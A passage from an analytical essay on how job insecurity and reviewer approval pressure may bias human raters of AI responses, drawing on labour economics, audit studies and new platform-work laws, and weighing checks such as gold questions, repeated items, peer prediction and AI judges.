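A rater with less to lose from dismissal also has less reason to read carefully. Suppose careful reading takes effort that she values at $20 a week, and a careless rater has a 2% chance each week of being caught and dismissed. If dismissal would cost her a premium of $3,000, carelessness costs her an expected $60 a week, so she takes care. If the premium is $300, the expected cost is only $6, so she skims. Shapiro and Stiglitz draw the same conclusion about workers who expect to leave soon anyway. Ratings from the last days of a project may therefore be less lenient but contain more mistakes.

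In the model, workers are identical and being dismissed carries no stigma. Real raters differ in what they could earn elsewhere, and a rater dropped by one platform may have to pass another unpaid test before she can work again. No one appears to have estimated the premium for people who rate AI.

Some evidence suggests, however, that online workers don't leave low-paying employers as readily as one might expect, given how easily they can switch on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much workers there respond to pay, using a large collection of advertised tasks and five experiments that had set payments at random. Both methods gave an elasticity of about 0.1, which means that an employer who cuts pay by 10% loses only about 1% of the labour on offer.

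This gives employers considerable power over pay. It is weaker evidence about approval pressure, because workers might accept lower pay for different reasons. Some may have no better work available, so losing access to an employer would hurt them. Others may not think it worth searching for a task that pays a few cents more, and they might hardly notice if one employer stopped using them. Dube and colleagues measured how workers responded to pay, not whether they changed answers to avoid losing work.

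### Auditors who come back

The case for interchangeable raters assumes that a relationship makes people more lenient, which can be tested with auditors. Companies that buy clothes, toys and electronics from factories abroad often commission inspections of working conditions there. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, examines 16,795 of these inspections, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors looked for problems such as child labour, excessive hours and blocked fire exits.

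Inspection teams recorded fewer violations if at least one member had inspected the factory before, according to the summary of *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. Short and colleagues compared inspections of the same factory and controlled for the number of earlier inspections, so the result probably doesn't just reflect factories fixing their faults over time. The summary also says that teams recorded fewer violations when the factory, rather than the buyer, paid for the inspection, which fits the results from Gujarat.

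It is less clear why returning auditors found less. They may have gone easy on managers they knew, or looked in the same places as last time and missed what was new. Either would be a reason to send someone else, but only the first would be leniency. Unlike in Gujarat, no second team measured what the auditors had overlooked.

Financial audits in the United States give a different result. The partner who leads the audit of a listed company must hand it over after five years. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential data from the industry's regulator on 3,333 companies and 3,852 changes of partner between 2008 and 2014. They found no evidence that audits got worse on average the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them.

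The one exception was that companies were more likely to announce corrections to past accounts in the two years after a change of partner, perhaps because the new partners had noticed old mistakes. The other measures of quality showed no effect, and with this many audits a sizeable one would have been hard to miss. Earlier studies, most of them smaller or from other countries, had variously found that rotation improved audits, harmed them or made no difference.

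These findings don't mean that long relationships are harmless. Five years may be too short for a partner to grow complacent, as Gipper and colleagues suggest, and American auditors also have to worry about inspections and lawsuits. Rotating the partner leaves the same audit firm in place, still earning the client's fee. A rater pool could have a similar weakness, because a supplier can give every task to a different person and still be just as anxious to keep the client.

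### What rotation costs

New people need time to learn, and audits took more hours after a change of partner, although the fees fell. For large and complicated clients, the incoming partner often seems to shadow the outgoing one before taking over. Changing the whole audit firm was more disruptive, and the regulator was more likely to find fault with the new firm's work in its first year.

In the factory inspections, less experienced and less trained teams also recorded fewer violations. Among teams with nobody over 30, the first additional year of experience was associated with roughly 6% more recorded violations, with progressively smaller increases for later years. An inexperienced auditor may want to be strict but not know how to spot a faked payroll. Similarly, a new rater could approve an answer that cites an invented court case because she hasn't learned to check citations, and her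 rating would look lenient.

Short and colleagues measured experience as years worked for the auditing company, not visits to a particular factory. The company could therefore send experienced auditors to factories they had never seen and keep most of their skill. Raters who move between projects also keep some of their skill, though they have to learn new guidelines. A supplier that treats raters as disposable loses all of that skill whenever it drops one, which is a reason to move raters between projects instead.

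Some raters can't easily be swapped for others. A supplier might have a thousand people who can judge whether a reply is polite, but only three who can judge advice about a rare heart condition. Giving the heart question to the next available rater would prevent any relationship between rater and reviewer, but it would also make the feedback much less useful. The three specialists can probably be candid without much risk anyway, because they are hard to replace and may have good jobs elsewhere.

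### Who is left in the pool

A supplier can make its ratings more favourable without changing any rater's mind. Suppose 100 raters each judge 200 similar replies. Half the raters honestly give each reply a 3, and the other half honestly give it a 5. The reviewer favours a 5. As in the earlier example, he marks 25% of the ratings he disagrees with as wrong, and 5% of those he agrees with.

| Chance of removal per bad mark | Raters left who give a 3 | Raters left who give a 5 | Average score |
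|---|---|---|---|
| No removals | 50 | 50 | 4.0 |
| 2% | 18 | 41 | 4.4 |
| 5% | 4 | 30 | 4.8 |

The remaining raters agree with one another far more than the original hundred did, and their scores are higher, but all of them are honest. If the reviewer had favoured a 3, the scores would have fallen. The supplier could weaken the effect by recruiting replacements with the original mix of opinions, though an entry test marked by the same reviewer would screen out many people who disagree with him.

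Removing raters isn't always a mistake. If the replies do deserve a 5, the supplier has removed its less accurate raters. Gipper and colleagues found that when an audit partner left early for no obvious reason, the previous year's accounts were more likely to need correcting, so audit firms seem to have moved some partners because their work was poor. *The Politician and the Judge* describes a similar trade-off in elections, which let voters remove officials whose aims differ from their own but also tempt officials to do what is popular when they know it is wrong.

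Raters who leave by choice can also change the makeup of the pool. A lawyer who could earn as much elsewhere has a small job premium, so she risks little by disagreeing with a reviewer, or by quitting if he keeps marking her down. The raters who stay are more likely to need the work, so the average pressure in the pool rises even if the supplier treats everyone as before.

A supplier could distinguish a change in the pool of raters from pressure on them by tracking each rater's scores. If the average score rises while each person's scores stay the same, the pool has changed. If the same people give higher scores, they may be responding to pressure, or the replies may have improved. The supplier could rule out improvement by having them rate some old replies again. The results for judges in Pennsylvania show that pressure can affect decisions without any change in who holds the job. The two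 effects have not been measured separately in people who rate AI.

### Raters who expect an AI to replace them

Many raters suspect they are training their own replacements, which might include AI judges, but it isn't obvious how this should affect their ratings. An AI judge that takes over one project makes that job less worth protecting, but if AI judges take over everywhere, similar jobs become harder to find. The job premium formula gives a rough idea of how these two effects combine if the rater's weekly advantage stays at $300 and the chance of removal stays at 2% per bad mark.

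| How long the job would last | Time to find a similar one | Job premium | Pressure per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indefinitely | 10 weeks | $3,000 | $12 |
| About 6 weeks | 10 weeks | $1,125 | $4.50 |
| About 6 weeks | 30 weeks | $1,500 | $6 |
| Indefinitely | 30 weeks | $9,000 | $36 |

The pressure is greatest for a rater who expects to keep her job while other rating work disappears. She might be one of the few people a supplier retains to check the AI judges. The pressure wouldn't necessarily lead her to approve more replies. If the client pays her to find errors the AI judge has missed, she has a reason to disagree with it often, because the client gains nothing by paying someone who always agrees with it.

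A rater who expects her job to end within weeks has less reason to please anyone or to be careful. She might skim the replies or secretly ask a chatbot to rate them. Carelessness seems more likely than sabotage because it saves her time immediately, while sabotage would achieve little unless many others joined in.

Raters are probably most tempted to sabotage when they evaluate the AI judge itself, as one worker on Google projects did, because marking it down might seem like a way to keep their jobs. The contractor who admitted choosing the worst responses didn't give this reason, though.

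A supplier could test how the prospect of replacement affects ratings by truthfully telling a random half of its raters that an AI judge will take over their project next month, and telling the other half only after comparing the two groups' ratings. If the informed raters became more eager to please, their scores would move closer to what the reviewers prefer. If they became careless, they would work faster and answer gold questions less accurately. If they were determined to sabotage the project, they would do worse than chance on those questions.

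## Which arrangements make candid ratings more likely?

Raters are most likely to be candid when an honest rating is also the safest one for them to give. A supplier can do this by checking ratings against known correct answers, or by making sure that a rater's verdicts can't affect whether she keeps the work. Checking works better for questions of fact than for questions of taste, and secure work may make some raters careless, so most projects probably need both. Researchers have tested a few checks on people who rate AI, but only to catch carelessness. They don't seem to have tested whether any of these arrangements reduces leniency.

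### Questions with known answers

A gold question gives a rater a reason to look for the right answer instead of the reviewer's favourite.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose two criteria for golden questions. The answer has to be nearly certain, because if careful people split evenly on a question, a supplier can't tell careful answers from guesses. The question also has to look like the ordinary ones, or raters will save their effort for the checks. The researchers recommend using between a few dozen and a hundred golden questions, since raters can game a small set more easily.

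Researchers can find questions with a clear answer by running a reward model over the unrated pairs and keeping those where it most strongly predicts one winner. Experts can then remove any bad questions. On most of the six preference datasets tested, more than 90% of the model's most confident predictions matched the recorded choice.

They tried this with 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person chose the safer of two responses nine times, and two of the nine were gold questions. Half the participants saw the gold questions in their ordinary form, while the other half saw them with an added instruction on which response to select. Anyone who got both gold questions right earned a bonus worth half the base pay.

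| Form of the gold questions | Accuracy on the other seven, for people who passed | For people who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones by four more points, but with 45 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

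The added instruction also sometimes told people to choose the worse response. In one example, a user wants to make an ex feel bad on social media, and the instruction tells raters to select the response that explains how. A rater who followed her own judgment about safety would have failed the check. The check therefore partly measured obedience, which is a poor quality to select for if a supplier wants candour.

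Everyone in the experiment faced gold questions of some kind, so the experiment doesn't show that such questions make people more careful. Nobody in it had a reason to please a model's maker, either. To catch leniency, a supplier would need gold questions on which the lenient answer is wrong, such as a choice between a warm reply containing a false claim and a blunt, correct one.

Anyone who checks raters with gold questions, which have known answers, would have to be careful about where the answer key comes from. If past raters were guessing what reviewers liked, a reward model trained on their choices may make its most confident predictions about those preferences. Gold questions based on those predictions would then push raters toward the same bias.

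### Asking the same question twice

Many comparisons have no right answer, so suppliers often have an expert check a sample of each rater's work. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate that for three of the four preference datasets they examined, an expert would need to inspect between 100 and 500 ratings to tell a careful rater from a somewhat careless one with reasonable confidence. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the expert knows what share of people would prefer each response. If a rater produces 1,000 ratings a week, the expert would have to check so many of them that the company could reasonably have the expert do the rating instead, but the expert's ratings would also need checking.

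One proposal is to give a rater some of the same items twice and count how often her two answers match. The check doesn't depend on the reviewer's opinion, so a rater with unusual views loses nothing by reporting them. In the proposal's model, a rater either judges an item carefully or flips a coin. If careful raters contradict themselves on 1% of repeated items, a rater who is always careful will match herself 99% of the time, one who is careful on four items in five about 89% of the time, and one who always guesses 50% of the time.

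In their calculations, this method generally needed fewer checks than expert review, especially on datasets where people are evenly divided. However, the model assumes that a rater contradicts herself equally often on every item, and a careful rater probably changes her mind most often on those close calls. One person scored two nearly identical requests about a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0, which suggests that some raters are much less consistent than the model assumes, although carelessness could also explain those scores.

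Repeating questions can expose guessing, but it can't detect leniency or conformity, because a rater who flatters consistently will pass. A rater who always chooses the warmer reply because her reviewer likes warmth will give the same answer each time. So will someone who always picks the longer reply without reading either.

### Bonuses without a pass mark

How a supplier uses the results of its checks also matters. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare a bonus for reaching a pass mark with pay that rises steadily with the rater's score. They judge each scheme by how far the company falls short of what it could achieve by observing the quality of the work directly.

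Quadrupling the number of checks cuts this shortfall to about a quarter of its original size when pay rises steadily, but with a single bonus, going from 100 checks to 400 cuts it only to about 44%. Under the paper's assumptions, no other kind of contract reduces the shortfall at a faster rate than steadily rising pay.

A pass mark does worse because raters aim to clear it by a small margin. More checks make a rater's score more predictable, so she can trim that margin. She still sometimes misses the bonus through bad luck, and because people in the model dislike risky pay, the company has to compensate her for that risk.

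Pay that rises steadily with accuracy might also weaken approval pressure, although their model doesn't include raters who want to please anyone. In the earlier example, an honest answer raised a rater's chance of a bad mark by 0.2, at an expected cost of $12 because she might lose her job. If a bad mark only cost her $2 of bonus, the expected cost would be 40 cents. A rater just above a 97% accuracy target would also no longer have a special reason to play safe.

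Raters still have an incentive to do whatever the supplier pays for. If it scores them on agreement with a reviewer, pay that rises steadily with the score gives them a small reason to agree with the reviewer on every item. The supplier would also need some way to remove people who can't do the work.

### Comparing raters with one another

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their reports relate statistically to other raters' reports, so it needs neither an answer key nor a reviewer. Simply paying two raters whenever they agree would reward the wrong behaviour.

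The earlier chatbot's replies are sound 80% of the time. If raters' impressions are right 70% of the time, two honest raters will agree on 58% of replies. A rater who calls every reply sound will agree with an honest colleague on 62%, so she earns more without reading anything.

A better rule subtracts the agreement that would happen anyway. It compares a rater's answer on one reply with her colleague's answer on a different reply and deducts any matches.

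| How the two raters behave | Agreement on the same reply | Agreement on different replies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 58% | 53% | 5 points |
| One calls everything sound, the other is honest | 62% | 62% | 0 |
| Both approve replies with bullet points | 100% | 50% | 50 points |

Under the improved rule, a rater who calls everything sound earns nothing. But if half the replies have bullet points and both raters approve exactly those, they earn about ten times as much as two honest raters, as the last row shows. An honest rater paired with either of them would earn nothing.

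Peer prediction can't distinguish a shared judgment from a shared bias, and raters who all guess what the same reviewer likes share a bias. Liu, Wang and colleagues also argue that such methods suit preference data poorly, because sincere raters can legitimately disagree. A supplier could add gold questions to catch some shared errors, but they wouldn't help much with matters of taste.

### Hiding the model and the reviewer

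A rater who doesn't know which system wrote a reply can't favour that system's maker. Hiding the source matters when raters compare a company's model with a rival's or a new version with an old one, but much less in ordinary training comparisons.

Hiding a model's name may not conceal its identity, because raters can learn to recognize its style. A supplier could check by asking raters to guess which model they rated after they submit their ratings. If they guess better than chance, something is revealing the model's identity. Removing places where the model names itself would help, but rewriting its prose would change what the raters are supposed to judge.

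A contractor worried about her reviewer would benefit more from not knowing his opinion. In the experiment by Robin and colleagues, workers moved toward the manager's views after learning them. A supplier could hide the reviewer's verdict until the contractor has submitted hers, and randomly assign reviewers with different tastes so that she can't predict who will mark her work. She may still infer what reviewers like from past corrections.

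Ratings should also be more candid if reviewers gain nothing from the model's success. An employee whose team hopes to release a model shouldn't decide whether its testers did good work. The pollution reforms in Gujarat created a similar separation through random assignment and central payment, alongside other changes. A reviewer with no stake in the model can still have strong tastes, and raters then have as much reason to conform as before.

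### Secure work, reasons and appeals

A supplier could promise each rater six weeks' work and dismiss her early only for listed reasons, such as failing factual checks or having a chatbot do the rating. She then couldn't lose the job during those weeks for giving an unwelcome rating. There is some indirect evidence from North Carolina that this protection would help, since judges' sentences there rose before elections only in the districts whose voters decided whether the judges kept their jobs.

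The pressure on the rater could return as her contract approached renewal, as it did for judges near an election. The supplier would therefore have to ignore her ratings when deciding whether to renew, except when checking them against known answers. Without those checks, a rater with a secure contract would be freer to criticise replies but could also get away with skimming them.

Telling raters why they were removed should reduce the guesswork. A rater who learns that she was suspended for slow work doesn't have to wonder whether her harsh ratings were the cause. But raters can also learn to conform from the reasons they are given. If a rater is told that she was too strict with a friendly reply, she knows that a higher rating is expected next time.

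Appeals reduce the chance that an honest answer will count against the rater. If appeals reversed half of all bad marks, the $12 pressure would fall to $6. But few raters will appeal if it takes an unpaid hour, and the reviewer who gave the mark is a poor choice to hear the appeal.

Some raters might speak more freely if the developer collected a second, confidential rating that the supplier never sees. Differences between the two ratings would show where people were conforming. This works only if raters trust that their answers will stay confidential, and it is hard to convince them of that in a team of three. Employees and outside evaluators would also need protection for criticism they voice to colleagues or publish.

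### What the new labour rules require

Some of these protections are starting to become law. The European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write its rules into national law. If facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise (The Legal 500, *The EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026).

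Under the directive, platforms may not leave dismissals to software. They must also tell workers how their software tracks and assesses them, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* reports that workers gain the right to have a human review significant decisions and to contest decisions about their working conditions.

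All but four EU governments missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026). Human Rights Watch found in late November that eight, including Germany, hadn't published a draft law.

The directive covers more than driving and delivery. Human Rights Watch lists translation among the types of work covered, so the directive would probably apply to a platform that uses software to manage raters in the EU. It might not apply to an outsourcing firm with ordinary employees and human managers, though those employees would have the usual employment rights. It does not cover raters outside the EU, such as those in Texas or Nairobi.

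The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted a global treaty, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy*, on 12 June 2026. It covers online work whatever the worker's employment status, including work done through subcontractors. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the kinds of work the treaty addresses. The treaty should therefore cover many AI raters, although a country can exclude limited categories of platforms or workers.

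The treaty binds only countries that ratify it. It takes effect a year after the first two ratifications, so June 2027 is the earliest possible date.

If an automated system suspends a rater, the treaty would let her request a review with "appropriate human involvement". She could also ask for a written explanation of significant decisions that reduce her access to work. The former Outlier worker who waited three months for an account to reopen could have used both rights. They apply only to decisions that an automated system generates, so a rater dropped by a human manager would need to rely on other parts of the treaty.

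One such part requires countries to prohibit suspensions and dismissals on discriminatory or "otherwise unlawful" grounds. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, argues that this prohibition covers arbitrary decisions, and that "suspension" can include blocking a worker's access to tasks while her account stays open. His reading would help raters on crowdwork platforms a good deal. But De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and courts may interpret the treaty more narrowly.

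Bot Populi criticises the treaty for not requiring platforms to disclose the objectives built into their automated systems. A rater might learn that software evaluates her but not whether it rewards her for agreeing with her reviewer. Neither the treaty nor the directive would stop a client from ending a project.

### AI judges

Replacing human raters with AI judges would remove approval pressure from individual ratings, because an AI judge has no wages to lose, but it could also make the ratings less accurate. The reward models that Liu, Cai and colleagues tested agreed with recorded preferences much more often on the clearest pairs than on the datasets as a whole. This suggests that AI judges are most reliable on the questions that people find easiest.

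AI judges also have biases. Researchers have found that language models tend to favour their own outputs when judging. This should do little harm when the same model wrote both replies, but it could decide a comparison between the judge's own reply and another model's. A developer could use another company's model as the judge, though models with similar training may favour similar replies. A judge trained on human ratings can also reproduce any leniency or conformity in those ratings.

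The developer can bias the results even though an AI judge is not under pressure. For example, it could try five judges and keep the one that gives its new model the highest score, which has much the same effect as a supplier dropping its harshest raters. The developer could prevent this by choosing the judge and its instructions before seeing any scores. It would still need people to check the judge, and those people could be worried about losing their jobs.

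### A test that a supplier could run

A supplier hiring for a real project could test whether job insecurity distorts ratings. It could pay 800 applicants to judge 60 short replies each as a trial. Half the replies would be correct, and half would contain a factual error that a careful person could find within a few minutes. The main measure would be false approval, the share of faulty replies that a rater marks as acceptable.

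A reviewer would read the ratings from a random half of the raters and choose which of those raters get next month's work. A lottery would decide for the other half, and the supplier would tell those raters that their ratings couldn't affect the outcome. The same share of each group would get the work.

The supplier would also randomly assign each rater to a reviewer who was either keen on the model or sceptical of it, and show the rater some of that reviewer's past comments. The reviewers and their opinions would be real, so nobody would be deceived. The table shows what to expect from raters whose reviewer controls the work, compared with lottery raters with the same kind of reviewer.

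| Effect of the reviewer's control | With a keen reviewer | With a sceptical reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency | More false approvals | More false approvals |
| Conformity | More false approvals | Fewer false approvals, but more correct replies rejected |
| Greater care | Fewer errors of both kinds | Fewer errors of both kinds |

Several of these effects could occur together, so the supplier should also collect some private verdicts. At the end, it could ask each rater to judge a random sample of the replies again, promise that the reviewer would never see her answers, and pay a small bonus for each correct one. If a rater officially approved a faulty reply but privately identified the error, she probably misreported her opinion the first time, though she might have noticed the error only on the second reading. If she missed it both times, she believed the reply was correct.

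If raters' rates of false approval typically vary by about 17 percentage points, 200 people in each of the four groups would usually be enough to detect a five-point difference between two groups. At three minutes a reply and $15 an hour, wages for the trial would come to about $36,000, plus the bonuses and the reviewers' time. The month of work would add little to the cost because the supplier needs to hire people for it anyway.

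The supplier could add some pairs of replies in which the faulty one is written in the style the reviewer likes. If raters who needed the reviewer's approval chose the faulty reply more often than the lottery raters did, their dependence would be affecting the kind of comparison that developers use for training.
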